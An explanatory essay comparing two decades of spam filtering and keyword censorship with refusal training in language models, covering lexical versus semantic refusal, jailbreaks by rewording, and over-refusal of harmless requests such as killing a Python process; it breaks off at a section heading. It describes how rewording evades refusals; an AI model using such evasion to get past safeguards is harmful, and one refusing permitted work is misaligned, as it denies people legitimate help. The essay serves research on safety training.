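# What two decades of moderation evasion predict about refusal training in language models

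## What it means for a filter or a refusal to read words or meaning

Content moderation means deciding which messages a service will carry. Email providers, social networks and governments have handed much of this work to software since the late 1990s, and people have been rewording blocked messages and trying again for about as long. The companies that build large language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt) now have a related problem, because they train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a poisoning, and some users reword the request. Researchers call an input a jailbreak if it gets a model to do what its training or safeguards should prevent.

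Researchers still dispute whether a model refuses a request because of its meaning or because of the words in it. How much the history of moderation evasion can predict about refusal training depends on the answer. Keyword filters failed in well-documented ways because they matched words. Refusals should fail in similar ways if they also depend on words, but much of that record may not apply if they depend on meaning.

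### How a keyword filter and a classifier decide

A keyword filter blocks or flags any text that contains a word or pattern on its list. If "kill" is on the list, the filter catches both "I'll kill you" and "kill the lights". The second phrase is harmless, so catching it is a false positive. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) describes such lists as inaccurate and hard to maintain, but notes that many platforms still keep one for some sensitive terms.

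A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to break a rule. People mark a large set of messages as acceptable or not, and a program works out which features go with which label. In the simplest version, the "bag of words", the features are single words, each with a weight, and the score is a sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. Suppose "kill" has a weight of +2, "Python" has a weight of −3 because few threats mention it, all other weights and b are zero, and the system blocks any message that scores above zero. "How do I kill a Python process?" scores −1 and passes. The filter reaches this result without understanding the question, since it would also pass a death threat that mentioned Python. Word order doesn't affect the score, and misspelt words in a threat add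 nothing to it.

Later classifiers start from embeddings, lists of numbers computed for each word from the words that tend to appear near it, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier built on these can flag an insult that never appeared among its labelled examples. It still tends to misjudge negation ("is not an idiot") and insults made of harmless words, such as "your brain is a bowl of jello", an example from *The History of Automated Text Moderation*. From about 2018 developers built classifiers on neural networks that represent whole sentences, and since 2023 some have skipped the labelled examples and asked a general language model whether a message violates a written policy. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that social platforms are now moving towards using language models this way, after roughly a decade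 of relying on trained classifiers.

Newer systems can represent what a sentence means, but their decisions don't necessarily use that representation. A network that can parse a whole sentence may still learn to block everything containing "kill" if doing so worked well enough on its training examples.

### How refusal training works

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos places training second in a five-stage pipeline, after the written principles a company wants its model to follow and before adversarial testing, deployment safeguards and live monitoring. The model that enters this stage has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (roughly a word), and it has no particular tendency to refuse anything.

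Developers then assemble training pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and the reply y they would like to see: a refusal if the prompt is harmful, a useful answer if it is not. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights to make those replies more probable. Written out for a reply of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to minimise is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which falls as the model puts more probability on each token of the desired reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

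That formula has no term for harm. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever feature of the prompt best predicts a refusal. If every training prompt containing "kill" is paired with a refusal, a rule about the word and a rule about the intent lower the loss equally well. Only examples that have the word without the harmful intent, or the intent without the word, can favor one rule over the other. The formula also sums over tokens, but once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is nearly automatic, so most of what training has to change is in the opening words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training does act mostly on the first tokens of the reply.

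A further stage usually works on comparisons. Graders, who may be people or other models, see two replies to one prompt and mark the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model r, which should score the preferred reply y⁺ above the rejected reply y⁻. It does so by minimising

− log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the same comparisons straight to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

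Both methods reward a model for its reply, regardless of the reason for it. A model that refuses a murder request because it contains the word "murder" gets the same reward as one that refuses because it understands the request. If the comparisons include few harmless prompts with frightening words, a model that refuses those too loses almost no reward in training. The result is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

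Some developers change the target text to get around this. In a worked example from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), the prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?" The model drafts a summary of its intended answer, checks whether that plan is safe, and then answers with the commands. By the time it checks the plan, it has written a few lines about process numbers, which presumably make the word "kill" a less dominant clue than it was in the question alone.

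### A test with two factors

A system follows a lexical rule if its decision about a text can change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. It follows a semantic rule if its decision depends on the meaning, however it is worded. Both terms describe the system's behaviour, not its internal mechanism. A plain keyword filter can only follow a lexical rule, while a language model might follow either kind or a mixture of both.

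Ordinary harmful prompts can't show whether a filter or a refusal responds to words or to meaning, because people asking for something harmful mostly use alarming words. A test has to vary the two separately, which gives four combinations of alarming or ordinary wording with a harmful or harmless request. The Python question combines alarming wording with a harmless request, since programmers routinely say "kill" for ending a process, which is a running program.

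| Request | Wording | Example | Lexical rule predicts | Semantic rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Alarming | "How do I kill a Python process?" | Refusal | Answer |
| Harmless | Neutral | "How do I stop a Python program?" | Answer | Answer |
| Harmful | Alarming | "How do I kill a person?" | Refusal | Refusal |
| Harmful | Neutral | The same request about a person, with no violent word in it | Answer | Refusal |

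A rule based on wording and a rule based on meaning disagree only when a harmful request sounds harmless or a harmless request sounds harmful. If a company tests its model only on blunt requests for help with murder and polite requests for help with programming, the model will get a perfect score whichever rule it follows.

The contrast between killing a process and killing a person comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for over-refusal in which a minimal edit turns a safe question into an unsafe one. The pair keeps the word "kill" and changes the harm. A model that answers the question about the process and refuses the one about the person is using something besides "kill", but it could still be using just the word "person". The neutral rows are needed to test for this because they keep the harm fixed and change the words.

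Real models rarely follow either rule exactly, so the results are refusal rates. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse 100% of harmful prompts in alarming words, 60% of harmful prompts in neutral words, 30% of harmless prompts in alarming words, and no harmless prompts in neutral words. Making a request harmful raises the refusal rate by 70 percentage points when the wording is alarming and 60 when it is neutral, an average of 65. Making the wording alarming raises the rate by 40 points for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones, an average of 35. This model's refusals depend mostly on meaning, but wording also has a substantial effect.

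The averages can mislead, though. A model that refuses only when a request is both harmful and alarmingly worded has an average effect of 50 percentage points for each factor, and so does a model that refuses when a request is either one. The first model complies with harmful requests that are politely worded, while the second refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, including some from programmers. An experimenter therefore has to report the refusal rate for all four combinations of harm and wording.

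Rewording a request can also change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues tried deleting phrases such as "without getting caught" from prompts, and they class this as a change to the request. That seems right, because someone who adds that phrase has revealed something about the plan. A refusal that reacts to it may therefore be following a semantic rule. For some harms, the alarming word is the only name for the thing, so the last row of the table stays empty.

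### What "surface-level" runs together

Critics of refusal training often call it surface-level, meaning its effect depends largely on wording or on the first words of the reply. The label covers several different complaints, and people regularly treat evidence for one as if it supported the others.

What does the refusal respond to? This is the question the four cells address.

Whether a refusal responds to words or meaning is separate from how far it extends beyond the training examples. A model could respond to meaning in plain English questions but fail to do so in a language or format that its refusal training never included. A crude word rule can extend very widely, since it applies wherever the word appears. If a model answers a misspelt request, the cause could be either the changed wording or the greater distance from the training examples. An everyday synonym in an everyday sentence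 is a much cleaner test of wording. Röttger and colleagues caution that failing their prompts reveals a specific weakness, but a good score does not necessarily demonstrate a general strength.

A model might carry an internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer the harmful ones, much as a moderation team might flag a post and never take it down. Researchers look for such a signal with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from a model's internal activations. Refusal training that acts mainly on the opening words of a reply would be consistent with this gap, since the signal could remain when a reply begins differently.

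These problems need different repairs. For sensitivity to words, Röttger and colleagues suggest training on contrasting examples, so that the model also sees "kill" in harmless prompts. If refusals don't generalise far enough, the model needs a wider range of training prompts. If the model already recognises the harm, neither repair addresses the cause, and developers would do better to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal, or to detect the recognition with a probe and act on the result.

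### Positions in the dispute

Röttger and colleagues make the clearest case that refusal can work as a learned keyword filter. They call the problem "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words and often rely on rules as simple as refusing prompts that contain "killing", without taking in the whole prompt. They suggest that in the safety training data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, words like "killing" probably occurred mostly in unsafe contexts and seldom in figures of speech, though they could not check this because Meta had not published the data. They also point out that the Llama 2 model was ten times the size of one from the French company Mistral, and generally more capable, yet refused more harmless prompts, so a lack of ability is not the obvious explanation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Mistral had deliberately left its model unmoderated.

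Three years later, Zhang and colleagues reach a more limited version of the same view. They conclude from experiments on eight openly downloadable models that part of current safety behaviour depends on wording. They state that they have not shown safety training to be the cause.

A rival view is that refusal tracks meaning but has gaps. The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* describes jailbreaks roughly this way, as prompts that fall outside the distribution of the refusal training, and concludes that developers cannot reliably aim a model at a goal. It argues against optimists, including the researchers Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike, who by its summary think that current models already reason well about morality and that human values pervade the text they learn from. Someone who accepts that models understand what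 requests mean could side with either camp, because the two disagree about how much the gaps matter. The keyword-filter view and this one predict different mistakes. A word rule should make mistakes every day on plain English containing "kill", while a semantic rule with gaps should fail mostly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

Other writers doubt that platforms are a good guide in the first place. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a 2026 essay from Forum AI, which evaluates language models' answers, makes the comparison but also notes its limits. Its writer had worked on AI safety in Meta's generative-AI group and felt there that fifteen years of moderation dilemmas were arriving all at once. The writer recalls that people on social media misspelt slurs, put text inside images and used coded language that changed from week to week. Classifiers that looked at content were always behind, so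 the teams turned to behaviour, such as how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared a post.

A conversation with a chatbot involves no resharing. Companies can still look for patterns across accounts, but the essay calls the behavioural toolkit "severely diminished". That leaves them relying mainly on the content itself, which had proved so easy to disguise. If that is right, the platforms' problem applies to language models more than the platforms' best remedy does. The essay is one practitioner's recollection and contains no measurements. It also recommends putting most of the investment into training, which Forum AI says is most of its own work.

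Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). Their central example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. All the malicious content is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so to be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because someone can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context themselves.

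In terms of the four cells, their point is that nobody can fill in the first column for many requests, because the same sentence is harmless from a marketing department and harmful from a fraudster. Even a flawless semantic rule would refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both kinds of error, and they want the main defences to be email scanners, lists of dangerous web addresses, and after-the-fact review of accounts. That review may have hundreds of queries to judge by, while the model has only one.

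The argument is strong for emails and general biology questions but much weaker for "How do I kill a person?", where the harm is explicit in the text. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, such as sexual imagery of children, and say outright that aligning models is not useless. Cullen's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

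Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their focus from what a model can know to how much society can withstand. Their longer statement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. In May 2026, they argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting access to advanced models gains a few months at most, because openly available models catch up. They would rather fund screening of synthetic DNA orders and security testing for schools and hospitals. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, but their case now depends less on the quality of refusals.

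Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to spot misuse from an account's history than to build safety into the model. But Forum AI's writer, a former Meta employee, thinks most of the useful behavioural signals disappeared along with the network. The moderation record can inform this remaining disagreement.

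## Email spam against SpamAssassin, 1998 to 2010

Email has the longest record of people rewording messages to get past software, and its defenders went furthest in judging the sender as well as the text. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, most of it advertising or fraud. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, described how the contest between spammers and filters began. Early spam had such predictable subject lines that an email program could discard it by matching a few phrases. When filters started to scan the body of the message, spammers broke up the telltale words with stray punctuation or with formatting code that the recipient's screen would hide. Some filters then removed the added punctuation and code before matching, and counted them as further evidence of spam.

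The later stages are unusually easy to measure because SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, is open source. Researchers can run its old releases on old spam.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin has several hundred rules, most of which are patterns to look for in a message's text or in its header, the lines that record the sender, date and route. Each rule has a score, and the program adds up the scores of the rules that match, much as a bag-of-words classifier adds up the weights of single words. If the total reaches a threshold, usually 5.0, the program flags the message as spam.

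In an invented example, a message advertising a drug matches four rules: the drug's name (2.4 points), a malformed date (1.2), a subject line in capitals (1.1) and a stock sales phrase (0.9). The total is 5.6, so SpamAssassin flags it. The rule for the drug's name is lexical, so it no longer matches if the sender misspells the name. The total then drops to 3.2 and the message gets through, although any reader still understands the offer. If the maintainers add a pattern for the misspelling, they might give it 3.0 points, more than the original rule, because honest senders have little reason to spell the name that way. The altered message would then score 6.2, more than the original did.

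The threshold matters as much as the patterns. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to choose a threshold such as 8.0 or 10.0. At 8.0, the invented message would arrive unaltered. Providers accept that because losing a real message usually harms a user far more than seeing a junk one.

People wrote many of the patterns, but a program set the scores. According to Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, early versions used a genetic algorithm, which improves sets of scores by trial and error, and versions since 3.0.0 have used a perceptron, a very simple neural network. Both methods search for scores that make few mistakes on mail already sorted into spam and non-spam. SpamAssassin is therefore part keyword filter and part classifier. The full product also checks lists of known spamming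 addresses and databases of known spam, and it learns word statistics from a user's own mail.

### Six releases against twelve years of spam

The most informative study of how spam changed around these rules is *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010). They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases over 2,223,353 spam messages from the Spam Archive, a collection of mail received by trap addresses between 1998 and 2010. They tested only content rules, which look for patterns in the text and header. They had to switch off every check that relied on blocklists or other outside information, because nobody had kept complete copies of those lists from earlier years.

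| Release | Date | Rules | Added since the release above | Removed since the release above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Maintainers replaced many rules with each release. More than half of the rules in the January 2007 release were absent from the June 2005 release.

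Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the new rules in each SpamAssassin release matched the average message from each year. The count was highest around the year the release came out and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was less than a year old when the data ended. Rules from the 2002 release faded most slowly, probably because some of the oldest tactics stayed in use for years.

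For each message, they also found which release had the most rules that matched. The January 2007 release was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but for under 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor, did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Maintainers had built each release from spam they had already seen, so it was somewhat out of date by the time users installed it.

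Spammers kept using old techniques after new ones arrived. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of messages, the 2007 release for more than 15%, and even older releases for the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed that their old tricks worked. The share of spam that the 2007 release matched best also rose again in 2010, and they suggest that spammers may have noticed that the newer release missed an older technique and gone back to it. The maintainers had removed 253 rules for the 2009 release, which makes such a gap plausible. Guerra and colleagues warn against treating spammers as a single opponent who always replaces old techniques with new ones, and they propose running old and new filters together. The same concern would apply to a company that retrains a model on the latest jailbreaks and drops earlier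 ones from its training data.

Finally, they grouped messages by which releases flagged them at the 5.0 threshold:

- **41% of messages** were easy for most releases. The 2002 release caught 57% of them and the 2007 release caught 98%. Guerra and colleagues think these were mostly messages that named pills and the like without disguise.
- **36%** got past the early releases, which caught 7% at most, but the last two caught at least 99%.
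- **12%** mostly escaped until the 2009 release, which caught practically all of them.
- **11%** were hard for every release, and none caught more than a third. Most of these dated from before 2002, and an earlier filter had probably driven them down so far that the maintainers no longer kept rules for them.

At the end of the period, about 20% of spam was still undisguised, and almost half was of a kind that SpamAssassin began catching with its 2007 release. Spammers were therefore still sending a great deal of mail that an up-to-date filter would flag easily.

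The archive contains no legitimate mail, so the study could not measure false positives, and a release that flags too much can look better than it is. The 5.0 threshold assumes that the blocklist checks are running, so the detection rates with content rules alone are probably lower than those users saw at the time.

### Whether the filters caused the change

Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline after each release to spammers noticing detection and changing their tactics. This is plausible, but the timing does not prove it. According to the study, maintainers mostly wrote rules once a kind of spam exceeded about 10% of the total. Any kind of spam that maintainers target near its peak is likely to become rarer afterwards, even if the filter has no effect. The study does not compare techniques that got a rule with similar techniques that didn't, which would be needed to separate the two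 explanations.

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett tracked words through a year of spam from 2002 and found that some, such as "free" and "click", kept recurring, while others appeared in a burst and vanished. In April 2003, spammers sent a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and within months few of the words peculiar to that campaign were of much use for prediction. A rule written for those cards would have stopped matching even if no filter had ever used it. Spam in 2006 was also unusual, and Kaspersky's *Security Bulletin 2006* singled out its use of graphics. The 2007 release may fit the 2006 spam partly because of a fashion that was about to pass anyway.

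Spammers used formatting code heavily in 2003 to break up words, and the practice began to decline at the end of that year. SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in the June 2004 release. Guerra and colleagues take this as evidence that detection drove the technique out, but the decline began about half a year too early for SpamAssassin to be the cause. Other filters may have caught the technique sooner. Spammers had to get past many filters at once, so SpamAssassin's release dates are only a rough guide to when filters in general began detecting a technique.

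Researchers disagree about how much spam changed overall. Guerra and colleagues cite Terry Sullivan's 2004 analysis of 2,500 messages, in which he attributed 70% of the variation in SpamAssassin's results to a component that stayed stable over time and only 16% to one that changed. Sullivan called spam's volatility a myth. Wang, Irani and Pu followed the Spam Archive over fifteen years for *Is Email Business Dying?* and got the impression that spam had become more capricious. Both findings can be true if most spam stays the same while a minority changes fast.

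### Techniques that died out and techniques that stayed

The best evidence that filters had an effect comes from spammers' habits that were unrelated to what they were selling, because a change in products probably wouldn't have ended them. Subject lines entirely in capitals appeared in 13% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule for them and 1% afterwards. A malformed message number that imitated Microsoft's Outlook program fell from 23% to 1%.

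Calton Pu and Steve Webb had used terms from biology to name such patterns in a 2006 study of the same archive. A technique goes extinct if its share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero during the study. It coexists with the filter if its share holds up through the end of the study even though the filter can detect it. Their third category, complex, covers techniques whose share swings widely or that combine the other patterns. Pu and Webb classed 48% of 495 SpamAssassin tests as extinct, 13% as coexistent and 39% as complex.

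Those percentages come from *Spam Construction Trends*, in which Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages that arrived in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They found 51% extinct, 31% coexistent and 18% complex. The extinct share is close to the original study's, but the other two shares differ.

Even the agreement deserves some caution. Pu and Webb never published their method for sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise one. For each test s they computed

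c(s) = Σₙ |f(s, n) − f(s, n+1)|

where f(s, n) is the share of messages in month n that match the test. A high total made the technique complex. If the total was low, they checked whether the technique was still present, giving the most weight to the final months, and they classed whatever failed this check as extinct. A test that had hardly ever matched anything would therefore count as extinct too, although nothing had died out. Irwin and Friedman had less than a tenth as many messages per month as Pu and Webb, and some of their mail had already got past another filter. They say themselves that these differences severely limit the comparison. The safest reading is that roughly half of the tests matched little or nothing by the end, and that a substantial minority went on matching.

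Guerra and colleagues list ten clear examples of spam techniques that died out and ten that survived. They do not spell out the reason for the difference, but the lists suggest that the survivors were harder to correct. The techniques that died out were mostly slips such as invalid dates, capital letters and clumsy forged headers, which a spammer could easily correct once in the sending software. Half of the survivors, judging by the rule names, involve the greeting that a sending computer transmits to the receiving one. In one of these cases, the share of spam that matched the rule rose from 2% to 9% after the rule appeared. By then spammers were sending much of their mail through botnets, networks of hijacked home computers, and the greeting often reveals that the sender is a home computer. Hiding this was presumably harder than fixing a date. The growth of botnets would also have increased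 the share of such messages whatever the filters did.

The difficulty of giving up a technique can't explain every case. The share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, though spammers could surely have left them out. Pu and Webb thought some condition in the environment kept the technique in use, but neither study identified it.

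### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), published two years before Pu and Webb's paper, expressed the idea of cost mathematically. It modeled filtering as a game between a sender who wants spam delivered and a filter meant to stop it without blocking real mail.

The filter in their model is naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word, much as SpamAssassin adds up rule scores. Write gap(x) for the amount by which a spam message x exceeds the filter's threshold. The sender looks for an altered version x′ that lowers the score by at least gap(x) and costs as little as possible. If W(x, x′) is the cost of the alterations and ΔU is what the sender gains from getting the message through, the sender makes the change only if

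W(x, x′) < ΔU

and otherwise sends x as it is. The cost includes lost sales, since a message that nobody can understand sells nothing. In the invented SpamAssassin example the gap was 0.6 points, and removing any one of the four matches would have closed it. A sender in this model would therefore leave the drug's name alone and fix the capitals or the date, which cost less to change.

The filter then takes the sender's reasoning into account. For every incoming message x′, it works out which spam messages such a sender would have turned into x′, and adds up how likely each of those was:

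P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the sender would send as x′

This includes x′ itself, if the sender would have had no reason to alter it. A message that looks innocent only because it contains some innocent words is now suspect.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The sender gained 20 units for fooling the filter and lost one unit for each word changed, though in one version the loss depended on the word's length. The table shows the results under the lowest of three penalties for blocking a legitimate message.

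| What the sender does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds innocent words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the filter prepared for this tactic recovered all of the lost performance. It also blocked fewer real messages, and none in two of the three cases, because when spammers nearly always disguise their mail, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be genuine.

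Synonyms were harder to deal with. The prepared filter still missed about a third of the spam, probably because a synonym replaces a word that marks the message as spam, while added words leave it in place. This case is the closest to the dispute about refusals, because the sender changes the words but keeps the meaning. The filter caught the rest of the spam without understanding the messages. All the synonyms came from WordNet, a published database of English words, so the filter had a list of every possible substitution in advance. It would have had no such list for newly invented slang.

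The researchers also let the two sides play repeatedly, and the game never stabilized. Once senders had used a set of innocent words heavily, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, so the senders dropped them. The words then began to look innocent again and the senders went back to using them, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The apparent return of an older technique in 2010 resembles this cycle, although one instance is weak evidence.

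The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the sender knows exactly how the filter weighs every word. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how a sender could learn enough about a filter to get past it. They found that a sender could do this efficiently against filters that add up weighted evidence, so the sender's ignorance protects the filter less than it might seem to.

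Another assumption is that nobody has tampered with the filter's training data. Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) describes spammers who padded their messages with scraps of novels and poems. Users' reports were supposed to improve the filter, but these messages could make it worse whether or not the recipient reported them. If the recipient deleted one without reporting it, the filter would take it for legitimate mail. If the recipient reported it, the filter would treat ordinary words as slightly more like spam, and real messages that used those words would be more likely to be lost.

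Brunton also explains how filtering changed who sent spam. Filters blocked ordinary sales pitches made of familiar phrases, and the small profit on a bottle of pills could not cover the cost of so many blocked messages, so the merely opportunistic sellers left. The criminals who remained turned to identity theft, credit card fraud and malicious software, where one success could bring in thousands of dollars. They also turned to botnets, which made it cheap to send far more mail. In the model's terms, filters raised W, and the senders who stayed in business were those with a large ΔU.

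### From the message to the sender

Spammers could easily change their wording, so email providers looked for something harder to change. Administrators had shared lists of abusive internet addresses since the 1990s, and a server using such a list could refuse mail from those addresses without checking its content. Ferrara's *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) describes a gentler version called greylisting, in which the server rejects the first message from a doubtful source and accepts a later attempt. This worked for a while because spammers seldom tried again.

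Botnets weakened the address lists. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined about two million spam messages from 2006 to 2009 and found the hijacked computers spreading widely across the internet. Earlier research had found spam concentrated in a few ranges of addresses, which had made blocking look promising.

Large providers later calculated a reputation for each sender. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google did this for Gmail. The system counts spam and non-spam messages from each source, which may be a numerical internet address or a domain such as example.com. It relies on automatic classification and on users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail turns these counts into a score and sends messages from sources with a very low score straight to the spam folder. Misspelling a drug's name in a new message does not change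 the record of the last ten thousand messages from the same domain. Most large providers used reputation in some form by April 2009, according to Dark Reading's *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009).

Sender reputation is unreliable if spammers can forge other people's domains, which the original design of email allowed. Two standards addressed this problem. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. These standards allow a reputation to be tied to a domain that the sender demonstrably controls. Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes a system that worked this way.

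Taylor and colleagues report that spammers adapted to this too by moving to free webmail services, whose mail passes authentication and comes from a domain with a good reputation. They opened thousands of accounts and got people, some paid and some unwitting, to solve the puzzles meant to keep programs out. The providers then had to judge individual accounts. They found outgoing spam harder to stop than incoming spam because they often didn't learn how the recipient's server had classified it.

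The third change was in the amount of training data. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace the move from public blocklists to classifiers that large companies train on messages pooled from many customers. The more mail a provider handled, the better its classifier became. A new campaign might look harmless on each of a thousand small servers, but a company that received all thousand copies could quickly recognise it as spam.

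By most accounts, combining reputation with better classifiers worked. Ferrara describes detection at the largest providers as nearly perfect, and Gamba and colleagues say that far less spam reaches inboxes there than in the mid-2000s. It is hard to tell how much each method contributed, because the companies introduced them together and keep the details secret. The combination also hurt small and independent senders, who now struggle to get their mail delivered and often can't find out why. The old blocklists had fairly open criteria and an appeals procedure, but the industry group that now sets much of the practice does not open its proceedings to the public.

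Email therefore gives some support to those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would judge misuse by an account's history. But spam goes to people who don't want it, and millions of them report it. The person who receives a chatbot's harmful answer is usually the one who asked for it, so an AI company that enforces its rules by account has to find the misuse without complaints from recipients.

### Email filtering in 2025 and 2026

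Authentication is now nearly compulsory for bulk senders. After Google first required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Stricter rules followed in February 2024 for senders of 5,000 or more messages a day. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these senders to use both SPF and DKIM, and to publish a DMARC policy telling receivers how to handle mail that fails the checks. Google also tells them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. In October 2024 tech360.tv reported that, by Google's figures for the first months, there were 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer over the year. Google began to enforce the rules more strictly in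 November 2025, and mail that breaks them may now bounce temporarily or permanently.

These figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. The rules give every bulk sender an identity that complaints can be linked to, and they make each new identity cost something.

Apache SpamAssassin is still in use. According to its project page, activity is low to moderate, version 4.0.2 came out in August 2025, and the rules get regular updates as spam changes. Volunteers still write some of those rules by hand, more than twenty years after the earliest release that Guerra and colleagues tested.

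The best-resourced criminals have moved from bulk mail to targeted phishing and business email compromise, according to Gamba and colleagues. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, typically to divert a payment. Such a message may go to one person and contain only a polite request to pay an invoice, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails applies to filters as well as to chatbots.

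## Keyword censorship on Sina Weibo and in Chinese rules for AI models

Censors, like companies that run chatbots, get little help from recipients. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, someone who writes about a protest generally wants the post to stay up, and so do their followers. Weibo's methods are also directly relevant to language models, because Chinese regulators have carried the keyword list over into their rules for AI.

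### Keyword matching first, human censors behind it

Researchers used to study Chinese censorship by recording which posts vanished, so they missed the posts that never appeared. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts avoided this problem by opening accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, including Weibo, in 2013 and submitting 1,200 posts that their assistants had written by hand. They also set up their own site inside China, closed to the public, and asked their software supplier's support staff how to censor it properly. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

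On most sites, a new post first goes through an automatic check, usually a form of keyword matching. The software either publishes the post or holds it for a censor, who usually reads it within a day or two and then publishes or deletes it. Censors also read posts that went straight online and delete some of them, usually within about 24 hours. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts. The sites held 40% of the researchers' submissions and never published 63% of those, or about a quarter of the total.

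The keyword stage had almost no effect on which subjects the system suppressed. King and colleagues compared posts about collective action, such as street protests, with posts about other news, and posts that supported the government with posts that criticised it. Writing about collective action raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, but supporting the government made no clear difference. The compared posts used the same keywords, so a word list was unlikely to have caused the increase. The researchers estimated that automatic review accounted for only about 0.3 of a percentage point of it.

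The human censors judged posts by something close to their meaning, while the software checked for particular words. The software held slightly more posts that favoured the government than posts that opposed it. "Corruption" seemed to be among the words that triggered it, and supporters often used that word when they praised a new anti-corruption policy.

Site owners could choose whether to turn on automatic review, and government-run sites used it the most. King and colleagues attribute this to penalties. A government employee who lets a protest post through can lose their job immediately, while private site owners want to publish as much as they can to attract users. The number of harmless posts a site held for review therefore depended on who would face the consequences of each kind of mistake.

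### Reposting 608 censored posts in different words

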